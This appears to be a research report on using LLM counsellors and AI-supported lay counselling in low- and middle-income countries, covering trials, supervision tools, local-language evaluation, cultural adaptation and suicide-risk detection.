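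Users liked the chatbot's privacy because a visit to a psychiatrist can damage a young person's reputation. Some of the professionals worried about not knowing who ran the service, and one said she would never let her child use a programme whose administrators were anonymous. Dardas and colleagues suggest that users appear under a pseudonym while the service keeps their real identities in a separate encrypted file, which authorised staff may open only in defined emergencies. Privacy protections in the software are of limited use to people who share a phone with their family, as some participants did.

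The interviewees also differed over who should make the calls. Users trusted the helpers because they seemed approachable, whereas the professionals asked about qualifications and accountability. Accreditation might satisfy the professionals, though it would add training time.

Money and ownership were probably the most serious obstacles. One interviewee's organisation had cut staff after losing funding from the United States. Some interviewees thought the health ministry would need outside technical help and extra people to run STARS. Charities are closer to young people, but their capacity varies widely. In the trial, the research project provided recruitment, supervision and technical support, which a routine service would have to find elsewhere. This support matters to the result. In an earlier feasibility trial, users took fewer of the calls than in the full trial, and the researchers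 recommended better training and supervision before running the full trial.

Dardas and colleagues did not interview parents, ordinary clinic staff or software developers, and several of the researchers had helped create or test STARS. The interviews are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how often they would stop a programme. An LLM version would face all of these obstacles, and officials who already hesitate over a scripted chatbot would presumably hesitate more over an LLM.

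### AI that checks lay counsellors' sessions

AI can also help without the client seeing it. In the Shamiri programme in Kenyan schools, young lay providers lead the groups, and a system called shamiriAI produces reports for their supervisors. By early 2024 Shamiri had reached 76,344 young people with 1,195 lay providers and 111 supervisors. Many mistakes go unnoticed because humans review only 10% to 15% of the sessions. Lilan describes a system that could in principle check every session.

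It works in five steps:

1. A provider records the group session on a digital recorder. A coordinator uploads the file, and software reduces the background noise and marks the stretches that contain speech.
2. A speech recognition model turns the recording into text and labels the speakers. Shamiri's team started from Whisper, an openly available model, and trained it further on eight hours of their own sessions, in which people mix English, Kiswahili and Sheng, an urban slang. Other software measures features of the sound, such as pitch, pauses and how quickly speakers take turns.
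3. A program replaces the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders.
4. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, processes the transcript and the sound measurements. It scores the session from 1 to 7 on six aspects of fidelity, meaning how closely and how well the provider followed the method. It also writes comments with evidence from the transcript.
5. The supervisor receives a report and decides what to raise at the weekly meeting. The lay provider never deals with the AI directly.

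Speech recognition was the first weak point, with about one word in three wrong on ten test sessions. Lilan argues that most of the meaning was still preserved, and the text scored 0.77 out of 1 on a separate measure of similarity in meaning. That is probably adequate for judging a session's topic, but less so for checking whether a provider gave a short, specific explanation of the limits of confidentiality. The team did not measure how many names the third step missed, and suspects that the program handles places and organisations less well in Sheng and Kiswahili.

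The researchers then compared the AI's scores for 52 sessions with the average scores of two supervisors from other areas, who did not see the AI's ratings. The table reports two measures of agreement, the intraclass correlation and Gwet's AC2. The intraclass correlation measures how well two sets of scores agree on individual sessions, where 1 is perfect and values around 0 mean no agreement beyond chance. Gwet's AC2 also has a maximum of 1, but it counts close scores as partial agreement and can stay high when nearly all the scores are similar.

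| Aspect of the session | Average human score | Average AI score | Within one point | Intraclass correlation | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required contents present | 6.14 | 3.23 | 5.8% | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| Right topic and activities | 5.82 | 5.54 | 78.8% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Thoroughness | 5.78 | 4.81 | 40.4% | −0.06 | 0.49 |
| Clarity | 5.89 | 4.50 | 40.4% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Skill in leading the group | 5.87 | 6.46 | 71.2% | 0.12 | 0.74 |
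| Nothing from outside the method | 6.08 | 6.31 | 73.1% | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The AI marked providers down severely for leaving out required content. Lilan suggests that the AI looked for the scripted wording, while human supervisors accepted a paraphrase, and that recognition errors had garbled some of the short phrases it was looking for. A supervisor who believed these scores would reprimand nearly every provider.

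Lilan is more positive about topic, skill and keeping to the method, where the AC2 figures of 0.69 to 0.76 are higher than the 0.42 to 0.60 between the human raters. This comparison is too favourable to the AI because the human raters gave nearly every session an average score between 5 and 7. A program that gave every session a 6 would usually be within a point of them and would probably do well on AC2, but its intraclass correlation would be about zero. The narrow range of human scores lowers that correlation even for a good rater, so shamiriAI may be better than it looks. But a supervisor mainly needs to know which sessions went badly, and there is little evidence from these 52 sessions that the AI can identify them.

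The Shamiri team plans a larger trial to test whether supervision with AI reports is as good for students as ordinary supervision. If the reports let each supervisor look after 20 lay counsellors instead of ten, the 3,840 counsellors in the worked example would need 192 supervisors instead of 384. Wellcome's *Bridging the Treatment Gap with AI-Enhanced Supervision (BRIDGE-AI)* describes a similar project for primary care, which also aims to direct supervisors to the cases that most need attention and includes a pilot trial that will measure patients' outcomes.

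### Coaching, preparing and training counsellors

In Zimbabwe, the technology company Dimagi and Zvandiri, an organisation working with young people who have HIV, are testing an LLM coach called CATSCoach. Its users are Community Adolescent Treatment Supporters, aged 18 to 24, who counsel children and adolescents with HIV and help them keep taking their medicine. Over WhatsApp, the model plays a client in a difficult conversation, sets quizzes and comments on the answers. One supporter described practising with a character called Nancy, who was having trouble with her caregiver. The model does not observe real sessions, though its developers call it supportive supervision.

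More than 40 supporters tried an early version in English, Shona and Ndebele. They liked the role-play and the immediate corrections, but the coach rated them all at level 3 of 4 for proficiency, whatever answers they gave. Unless it can distinguish beginners from experts, it can't choose suitable exercises or show a supervisor who needs help. Users also found the replies too long, and some didn't recognise words in the Ndebele version, which borrowed from Zulu. Dimagi plans to test a revised version with 100 supporters. The published results consist of users' opinions, so they don't show whether anyone counsels better after using the coach.

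A University of Toronto-led project in Bangladesh uses AI to help para-counsellors, community workers with limited training, understand what clients tell them. The university's *U of T-led project explores use of AI* gives the example of a client who can't sleep, worries constantly and speaks of *manoshik chap*, roughly "tension". The phrase can refer to money, family or spiritual troubles, so an LLM that translates it as "anxiety" may mislead the counsellor. According to Wellcome's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors*, the para-counsellors' clients' conditions include psychosis as well as depression and anxiety.

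mPower's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Mental Health Settings*, by a Bangladeshi partner, explains that the assistant does not talk to clients. It suggests possible patterns of distress in a client's account and drafts guidance for the next session. Hasan, SP and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge*, compared two ways of supplying the model with local knowledge. One searches documents for relevant passages, and the other uses a knowledge graph, a map of facts and the links between them that experts have checked. The graph gave advice that was more relevant, clinically appropriate and usable. Good advice is a necessary first step, though the para-counsellor still has to use it well, and a mistaken suggestion about psychosis could do more harm than one about everyday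 worry.

AI can also train counsellors before they see patients. Lawrence and colleagues argued for this use over AI that talks to patients. Researchers funded by the University of Michigan's Strategic Initiative Fund plan a platform that would train and assess counsellors in Spanish for Latin America and in isiZulu for South Africa. There is still little evidence that AI training produces better counsellors in LMICs.

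Having trainees practise with an AI client would probably save little staff time. Shamiri's providers spend about six hours practising sessions while supervisors and peers give feedback. Each provider serves around 64 students, so that is less than six minutes per student. The better reason to use an AI client is that trainees can practise rare and frightening conversations, such as a disclosure of abuse, as often as they like before they have a real one.

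### A randomised trial of LLM advice to clinic staff

The best randomised evidence on LLMs that assist staff in an LMIC comes from general medicine. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most patients there. All the officers typed notes into the usual electronic record. For half of them, GPT-4o checked the notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they were free to ignore.

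The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers, 52 of them to the LLM, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group the officer was in.

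Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes no difference. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, control officers treated 585 patients and officers with the LLM only 90, while at another the numbers were 24 and 329. Adjusting for this is right, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment should be treated with caution. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

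The LLM did improve the officers' records. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 consultations gave better ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had it, with odds ratios of about 1.7. The model cost four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

Staff often did not fully follow the advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 cases with a red signal and considered the LLM's output at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4%. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o did, but better advice alone would not persuade busy staff to follow it.

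Counselling differs from this setting in ways that could make an LLM either more or less useful. Treatment failure was rare at Penda, whereas many people with depression still have symptoms after a full course of counselling, so good advice has more room to help. Two weeks is also too short to judge a treatment for depression. But lay counsellors don't normally type detailed notes for a model to check, and someone with two days' training is less able than a clinical officer to spot bad advice. In the red-signal cases, the reviewers judged about 4% of the LLM's outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

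### Comparing the three arrangements

Consultations in Nairobi were no shorter when an LLM supported the staff. An LLM that advises or coaches counsellors can improve the quality of counselling without reaching more people. AI supervision might eventually do both, if it allows one supervisor to oversee more counsellors. A government whose main problem is the number of people without care will therefore find it more attractive to use the AI alone or with a human helper, if those arrangements are safe and effective enough.

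Lay counsellors could also see clients in groups. With groups of ten, 230 counsellors could deliver eight sessions to all 288,000 people in the example, fewer than half as many workers as an LLM with weekly phone calls would need. Groups work well where clients already gather, such as in schools. Chatbots are more useful for people who live far apart, work irregular hours or would not discuss their troubles in front of neighbours.

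The table assumes, as before, that one AI user in ten needs three further sessions with a human. It also assumes 45-minute sessions and one supervisor for every ten workers.

| | LLM counsellor alone | Chatbot or LLM with a human helper | AI behind a lay counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks to the person | The software | The software, and a helper in a weekly call | The lay counsellor |
| Who answers for mistakes | The organisation that runs the service | The organisation, with a clinical supervisor responsible for the calls | The lay counsellor and supervisor |
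| Human minutes per user | About 14 on average, all for escalated users | 75 for calls, plus about 14 for escalation | 360 one to one, or 36 in groups of ten |
| Workers for 288,000 users | 86 | 566 | 2,304 one to one, or 230 in groups of ten |
| Supervisors | 9 | 57 | 230 one to one, or 23 with groups |
| What tends to fail first | Users drift away, and staff may not notice one in danger | Calls and supervision, once project funding ends | Staff ignore the AI or cannot judge its advice |
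| Conditions that favour it | Very few staff, mild symptoms, private phones, and a human service that can take escalated users | People available for phone calls, some supervisors, steady funding, and users who need encouragement to continue | An existing lay counselling programme, clients without private phones or with more serious symptoms, or places where groups can meet |

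## Building the counsellor and fitting it to local languages

An LLM counsellor has a chat window or voice that people interact with, a model that writes the replies, instructions or extra training that make the model act as a counsellor, a plan for the sessions, some record of earlier conversations, a check for danger, and staff who read a sample of the conversations. Mindsurf, the Mexican app, is a useful example because Angelucci and colleagues describe most of these parts in an appendix to their trial. Subscribers get a mood diary, an AI agent to talk to, audio and guided exercises, and questionnaires for checking their own symptoms. The free version has only the diary.

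### The model and its instructions

Developers of counselling services rarely train a language model from scratch. They start with a base model that a large company or laboratory has already trained, which may be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on its owner's computers, and the service sends each message over the internet and pays a fraction of a cent for the reply. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a health ministry or charity can run the model on machines it controls.

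Hosted models need little equipment, and the strongest are usually better than anything a small organisation could run itself. But confidential conversations then go to an outside company, often a foreign one, which may also withdraw the version the service tested. Running an open-weight model avoids both problems but takes engineers and costly chips, and a service with little money may be able to afford only a small model.

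Some models work too poorly in the local language to be used. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested five models on health questions from Rwanda in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model, gave reasonable answers in English but unusable ones in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

The developers then have to turn a general model into a counsellor. The cheapest method is to write a prompt, a set of instructions that the service sends with every message, often with a few examples of good replies. Anyone can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. Fine-tuning means training the model further on example dialogues, which changes its weights. It can establish a manner of speaking more firmly than a prompt can, but it needs a large set of good dialogues, which few languages have. With retrieval, the software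 searches a library of approved texts for passages relevant to the user's message and adds them to the prompt.

Mindsurf retrieves passages from a library that includes treatment manuals, standard texts on CBT, diagnostic classifications, and teaching materials on problems such as poor sleep and low self-esteem. Angelucci and colleagues write that the developers trained the assistant only on such material and that its replies draw exclusively on it. This can hardly be true of the underlying model, which must have learned Spanish from a much wider range of text, and a model can always add something that is not in the passage it has retrieved. Retrieval makes invented advice less likely, and it lets psychologists inspect the library before launch.

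The developers also restrict the agent to mental health. When someone asked it for a recipe, it said it could not provide one and briefly described the principles of healthy eating. That is better than a flat refusal, which might put off a nervous user who was only trying to start a conversation.

### A session plan and a memory

To keep an LLM to a treatment plan, developers can put a plan from a treatment tested in trials, such as problem-solving therapy, in the prompt. Or they can have ordinary software choose each lesson and leave the model to handle only the conversation within it. Software keeps to the plan more reliably, but it makes the service less flexible when a user arrives with an urgent problem.

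*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes Karabo, a South African prototype prompted to identify symptoms, explore the reasons for them, help the user question negative thoughts, and then suggest activities. In one test, someone played a young breadwinner who felt they had failed their family. In four replies in a row, Karabo suggested talking to family, friends or someone trusted. The fourth came just after the user had objected that the family would be ashamed. Software that kept a list of rejected suggestions could have prevented this.

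Mindsurf's agent talks freely with users and directs them to the app's exercises. Women in the trial used the app for an average of 242 minutes over six months, and use fell after the first month. A service with a similar pattern of use should therefore offer its most valuable exercises early, because many users will not reach the later ones.

An LLM keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the service stores it and sends it back. The service can store whole transcripts, a summary, or a few facts such as the last mood score and the activity the user agreed to try. Mindsurf's agent can draw on the user's mood diary. In a screenshot from the app, it greets a user by name, mentions that she reported feeling surprised and entertained that day, and asks why. A short record is probably safer than a long one. If an automatic summary wrongly records that a user's mother has died, the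 error will come back in every later session. On a shared phone, a greeting that refers to last week's conversation could also reveal it to a relative. Users should be able to read and delete what the service has stored about them.

### Danger checks and human review

The model that writes the replies is a poor sole safeguard because, over a long conversation, it can come to accept the user's account of things. Many developers, including Mindsurf's, therefore add a separate model that only checks each message for signs of danger. When Mindsurf detects a risk of self-harm, its agent acknowledges the distress and then, depending on how severe it seems, encourages the user to contact an emergency number, a helpline or the next of kin she named when she registered. Safety testing is needed to determine how often such detectors miss a person in danger.

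Mindsurf's staff review the flagged messages to see how many were false alarms. To find what the detector missed, they have to read a sample of other conversations, with identifying details removed. The developers also run regular stress tests with harmful or unusual messages and use the errors to improve detection.

Human review costs far more than running the model. In Rwanda, each expert assessment of an answer cost US$9.17, about as much as generating 2,000 answers in Kinyarwanda with an LLM. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of that price, checking the answer to one question per working day from each of the country's 60,000 community health workers would cost over US$13 million a year. They conclude that services will need automated checks.

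Reading a sample is feasible, though. Suppose each of the 288,000 AI users in the worked example has eight conversations, and staff read a random 2% of them, or about 46,000. At ten minutes each, this would take up the contact hours of about ten full-time counsellors. If the software missed a danger sign in one conversation in 1,000, there would be about 2,300 such conversations, and staff would read only about 46 of them. The sample would therefore help estimate how often the software misses danger signs, but it would not find most of the people affected.

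### App, WhatsApp, text message or voice

An app gives the developer the most control and can hold diaries and exercises, but users need a smartphone, storage space and the confidence to install it. WhatsApp is already on many phones and familiar to their users, which is why Forane and colleagues modelled Karabo's screen on it. A WhatsApp service has to follow the rules of its owner, Meta, and its messages appear in the same list as those from friends and family.

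Text messages work on any phone, but a single message holds only 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet and 70 in scripts such as Bengali, Hindi or Amharic. A reply of 600 characters takes four messages in English and nine in Bengali, which raises the cost for whoever pays for them. The developer would therefore have to make the model write much more briefly than most LLMs do by default.

Voice suits people who have difficulty reading, and it may feel more natural for talking about grief. It also adds speech recognition before the model and speech synthesis after it, and the recognition can go wrong as often as it did on Shamiri's recordings. In Rwanda, community health workers recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda after being told to find a quiet place and check the microphone. Linguists then corrected the transcripts against the recordings before any model answered. The good results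 from Rwanda are therefore results for clean text, and a caller on a noisy street would probably get worse answers. *Large language models for health equity*, a page from the global health organisation PATH, lists a study protocol for an LLM voice assistant in Nigeria, which should provide more direct evidence.

### Words for distress

Translating an English-language counsellor solves only part of the problem, because people describe distress differently across languages. The Bengali *manoshik chap*, for example, is broader than "anxiety". Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who leads the AI Lab at Makerere University in Kampala, told The Guardian (*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, 2026) that callers to a Ugandan helpline may not say "suicidal" or "depression", because "some of these words don't even exist in our local languages".

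The model may fail to recognise distress in what a user writes, or it may recognise it and reply in clinical terms that sound foreign or shaming. Forane and colleagues tried to avoid clinical language by replacing words like "depressed" with ordinary ones such as "tired" or "discouraged". Their test cases, which they wrote with a counselling psychologist, include descriptions of distress that a model could miss. One person has a chest that feels "heavy, like a weight" and prays without feeling heard. Another has an itching ear and worries that people are talking behind their back, which is what an itching ear means in the folk beliefs of many places. A model that lacks this knowledge might recommend a clinic visit for the ear or treat the remark as a sign of paranoia.

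A fixed list of danger words is especially likely to miss people who need help. UNICEF describes Buddy, a Ugandan chatbot launched in 2024 that connects a young person to a counsellor on the Sauti 116 helpline when a trigger word such as "rape" or "violence" appears. This method is simple and easy to check, but it depends on young people using the listed words, and someone who is ashamed will often say something vaguer.

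Speakers of the same language also vary. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) describes a collection of Swahili writing on health, including people's anxiety about visiting doctors and trust in them. A certified translator put the survey questions into Swahili, and two experts checked that they were fluent and culturally suitable. The researchers also recorded each writer's tribe, since Swahili is a second language for many who use it. A counsellor that works in Dar es Salaam may work less well in rural western Kenya.

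### Learning from helpline calls in Uganda and Tanzania

People's own accounts are the best source for how they describe distress. In August 2025, Butabika Hospital (2025), Uganda's national mental health hospital, announced an AI call centre with Makerere University and Mirembe hospital in Dodoma, Tanzania. Despite the name, the Guardian reported five months later that a chatbot offering therapy in local languages was still a long-term goal.

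For now the work is mostly on data. The recorded calls range from questions about opening hours to talk of suicide. Nakatumba-Nabende's team removes identifying information from the recordings and uses AI to search them for the ways that speakers of Swahili, Luganda and other languages describe conditions such as depression and psychosis. According to Wellcome, which funds the project, the call records will train both speech recognition and language models. The next step would be a model that searches the recordings for callers whom staff should ring back. A chatbot might follow, possibly by text message for people without smartphones.

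The middle step could be valuable even if the chatbot is never built, because it would help existing staff find urgent cases. But a recording doesn't come with a diagnosis, so clinicians have to judge which callers were depressed before a model can learn from them. People who ring a psychiatric hospital already suspect that they or a relative has a mental health problem, and those who would never ring may use different words. A voice can also identify a person after software has removed the name. At the launch, Abudu Waiswa of the Uganda Communications Commission said that sharing patient information requires the patient's consent, citing the constitutional right to privacy. Someone in a crisis can hardly weigh a request for consent, so it would be better to ask at the end of the call or on a later one.

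Ordinary text in Ugandan languages is scarce too. *Sunflower* (2025), which describes a language model for these languages, reports that much of the material was hard to access on the web, so the developers collected it from printed books, recordings and cultural archives. With a local station, Simba FM, they transcribed over 500 hours of radio talk shows. They also extended a set of 25,000 sentences that professional translators had put into Luganda, Acholi and several other languages. Talk radio is closer to how people speak than news articles are, though few callers speak as they would to a counsellor. Makerere researchers have also tested speech recognition, in Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues' *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025).

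### Fluency and cultural fit

Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, tested counselling advice in Bangla (Bengali). They gathered 625 real accounts of personal problems from public Facebook groups, a television advice programme and a questionnaire for university students. Two licensed psychologists wrote advice for 188 of the accounts, and three LLMs wrote it for the other 437.

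The researchers compared three prompting methods. The simplest was a plain request. The second added examples written by the psychologists. The full method also told the model to act as a compassionate adviser and to reason about the person's feelings and circumstances before answering. Another LLM, Grok 4, scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table leaves out the second method, whose scores fell between the other two.

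| Who wrote the advice | Empathy | Cultural fit | Clarity | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain request | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, full method | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, plain request | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, full method | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain request | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full method | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
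| Psychologists | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

All three models wrote clear Bangla from the start, but cultural fit was their weakest point throughout. A manager who only checks whether a few replies sound natural would miss this weakness. Better prompting closed roughly half the gap with the psychologists at almost no cost, so a service should try it before paying for fine-tuning.

The comparison with the psychologists is rough, because they answered different cases from the models and revised their answers together before scoring, while few real clients get advice revised by two experts. There is also some doubt about the AI judge, whose intraclass correlation with independent psychologists was 0.71 overall but only 0.57 for self-destructive thoughts and 0.59 for sexual abuse. An AI judge can therefore do much of the routine scoring, but people need to score the cases where a bad reply could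 do the most harm.

The test was also easier than real use. Many Bangladeshis type Bangla in Latin letters and mix in English, and the researchers' Facebook searches included the romanized terms *chinta* ("worry") and *kichu bhalo lagena* ("nothing feels good"). But they converted all the text to standard Bangla and removed emojis and regional expressions before giving it to the models. Each model also wrote only one reply per case, so the scores don't measure how well the models handle a conversation.

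Results from Rwanda are more favourable to LLMs, though they concern general medicine. Rutunda and colleagues asked 101 community health workers for questions about typical patients and accepted 5,609 of them. Local doctors and nurses wrote answers, as did the LLMs, and experts rated a subset on 11 measures, including understanding of the local context. In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5, beating the general practitioners by 0.83 points. Its best topic was mental health, at 4.63. In Kinyarwanda, the four usable models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still higher than the clinicians.

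So a national language with fairly little text online need not be a serious obstacle for a strong model, although the 0.15 figure is uncertain because the raters scored different questions in the two languages. Answers in Kinyarwanda used about 30% more tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge, but this raised the price only from 0.35 to 0.44 US cents.

Counselling may also require different skills. The raters apparently preferred the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones, which lost marks for omissions, but a distressed person often needs a short question more than a complete answer. The health workers had also learned in a one-day workshop to present the patient's situation and history in a fixed order, which someone writing about their marriage will not do.

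### Testing with simulated patients

Real conversations are private and hard to collect, so developers often have an LLM play the patient. One shortcut is to take a well-tested English character and tell the model that she is Bangladeshi and speaks Bengali. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested this shortcut with 12 characters whose depression ranged in severity. They changed only the nationality and language to make English, Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi versions, and had an LLM therapist interview each one.

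Five other models, or in one case the model that had played the therapist, then read the conversations of two characters at a time and chose the more depressed character. There were 66 pairs in each language. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, excluding pairs that a model called a tie. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model reading the conversations | English | Mandarin | Bengali | Hindi |
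|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 86 | 92 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 85 | 91 | 83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 80 | 71 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98 | 85 | 63 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 84 | 76 | 45 | 65 |

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the labels weakens the signs of depression in the conversations. That may be part of the explanation, but all five models read the same Bengali conversations, and two of them ordered more than 90% of the pairs correctly, so most of the signs must still have been there. The three small models, with about eight billion weights each, seem to have been bad at reading them. Their mistakes were also more serious in Bengali. DeepSeek-R1-8B never confused characters from different severity categories in English, but 77% of its errors in Bengali were of this kind.

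This is a reason for caution about small base models more than open ones, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is also open-weight. A charity that tests a small model in English and then launches it in Bengali could have a counsellor that cannot tell mild from severe depression. Newer small models may do better, and a developer could check in a day or two.

The larger models' scores differ by only a few pairs between languages, and both did worse in Mandarin than in Bengali, despite the huge amount of Mandarin text available. Differences that small probably depend on the particular conversations. Xu and Abdullah also had no clinicians or native speakers check the dialogues, so nobody knows whether the Bengali characters sounded like Bangladeshis. Simulated patients are useful for finding crude failures quickly, but a service can't rely on them to show that it understands its users.

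### Adapting the therapy to the culture

Most CBT exercises were developed for people who think of recovery as an individual matter. Forane and colleagues adapted two of them to Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become who they are through others. In behavioural activation, Karabo should suggest community events or prayer as well as hobbies. When a user has a harsh thought, Karabo should ask what evidence supports it and how their family might see the situation.

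To train the AI counsellor, the researchers cut a public set of about 31,000 artificial CBT sessions in English down to 5,711 short exchanges. An older GPT model then rewrote the counsellor's side in five passes. It added Ubuntu ideas, simplified the English, removed clinical terms, inserted Bible verses where it judged them helpful, and added African proverbs from a list of 100. Only a random selection of the suitable exchanges got a verse, so that scripture would not appear everywhere. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the rewritten exchanges.

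Three South African psychologists rated samples out of 5. The first three changes together scored 3.82 and the proverbs 3.86, but the Bible verses scored 2.36. One reviewer wrote that they would generally not bring religious comments into psychological practice. Forane and colleagues attribute the low score to Western professional norms and see it as support for their approach. This defence is weak because they also report that two of the psychologists they worked with are grounded in African psychology, and because it would allow almost any criticism to count as confirmation.

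Karabo's instructions let it assume that a user is Christian, which will often be right in South Africa but will sometimes offend a Muslim or a person who has lost their faith. It would be better to let the user raise religion first. In one of Karabo's test conversations, the user mentions reading the Bible and then asks for verses, and is pleased when Karabo supplies one. Karabo could also ask about a user's faith in one sentence before bringing up religion.

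The prototype has other weaknesses that a buyer should look for in any "localised" product. Choosing Setswana from the menu brings up a greeting from a fixed list, which is no evidence that the model can counsel in Setswana. The researchers acknowledge that an LLM trained mostly on Western data wrote the African adaptations. They also define the three core ideas of Ubuntu as connectedness, competency and consciousness in one place, but as control, commitment and challenge in their account of the training data, so it is unclear what the model learned.

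No one in distress has used Karabo. The researchers entered nine written cases and scored the conversations with an automatic tool. The tool gave one polite goodbye 0.018 out of 1 for coherence, although the user had just said that was all.

### Is the language ready? A checklist

Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the Rwandan study, told the Guardian that South Africa needs to ask, "Does this thing operate well in Zulu?" He doubted that the US regulator had ever considered it. An operator can answer that question for any language by following these steps with the exact model and prompt it plans to launch.

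1. **Collect real messages.** Ask a few hundred likely users how they would describe their troubles, with their consent, and keep the slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages. PATH lists a step-by-step guide to building test sets with the people who will use a system.
2. **List the local expressions for distress.** Experienced counsellors can supply many of them, including indirect ways of speaking about suicide and abuse. Check that both the counselling model and the danger detector understand each one.
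3. **Compare the replies with those of lay counsellors.** Native speakers with counselling experience should rate both for the same messages, without knowing who wrote which. They should score cultural fit and safety separately from fluency, and note any words from a neighbouring language, as in the Ndebele version of Dimagi's coach.
4. **Count the unacceptable replies.** A good average can hide them. If raters reject 8 of 200 replies, or 4%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, so a small test cannot show that bad replies are rare.
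5. **Test whole conversations.** Run them for 20 turns or more and over several days, and look for repeated advice, lapses into English and forgotten facts.
6. **Have people judge the most dangerous topics.** Automatic scoring is least reliable there.
7. **Test voice on real phone calls.** Measure how often the software gets the words on the distress list wrong, since an error in "and" matters much less than an error in "die".
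8. **Ring the helpline.** Someone who speaks the language has to answer at the hours when the chatbot is open.
9. **Repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changes.**

An LLM counsellor is not ready to work alone in a language if it fails on the danger words or the helpline. If the failures are in style or cultural fit, the operator could start by having lay counsellors read and correct the model's suggestions. With clients' consent, the counsellors' corrections would become the local examples needed for the next version of the prompt.

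## Detecting suicide risk and testing for harm

Some people who use a counselling service will be thinking about suicide, and a few will be in immediate danger. To keep them safe, the service has to detect the danger, respond helpfully, hand them over to a human who can act (known as escalation), and follow up to learn what happened.

Some users in danger drop out at every step between sending a message and speaking to someone. In an invented example, 200 users are in acute danger in one week, the detector flags 180 of them, and 162 of those get a reply with a working phone number. Half of the 162 call it, and the line answers 60% of calls, so 49 of the 200 speak to someone. Flagging 99% of the users instead of 90% would raise that to about 53, while answering 90% of calls would raise it to 73. This suggests that a service whose helpline often goes unanswered should spend any additional money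 on answering more calls before improving detection.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes what clinicians usually do when a young person discloses suicidal thoughts. They judge how severe and immediate the risk is, connect those at high risk to emergency services, and encourage contact with parents or other trusted adults. They may also write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, coping strategies, people to turn to and ways to keep dangerous items out of reach. An LLM could help a user draft such a plan, but most of the other steps need someone nearby. Text-message crisis services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but researchers have not established that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

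### How well software detects danger

Software detects explicit statements of suicidal intent more easily than hints. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested several LLMs on crisis messages and found that all of them handled indirect signals poorly, relied on stock phrases and often misjudged the user's circumstances. The messages came from 12 existing datasets, all in English, according to the study's preprint, *Between Help and Harm* (2025). LLMs would probably do worse in Luganda or Bengali.

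The most useful evidence from a poorer country comes from Lebanon, where a charity called Embrace and the health ministry run the only suicide prevention helpline. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained LLMs to sort its calls by risk. The recordings stayed at the helpline, where software transcribed the Levantine Arabic speech and removed names, and the researchers received only the text. The operators had asked callers a standard set of questions about suicide. The researchers counted a call as high-risk if the caller had thought of a method, intended to act or had a plan.

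The test set had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. The table compares two large models before and after fine-tuning on 237 other calls. A specialist Arabic model received the original text, and a general model received a machine translation into English.

| Model | High-risk calls found (of 18) | False alarms (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic text, before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic text, after fine-tuning | 12 | 3 |
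| English translation, before fine-tuning | 11 | 6 |
| English translation, after fine-tuning | 16 | 6 |

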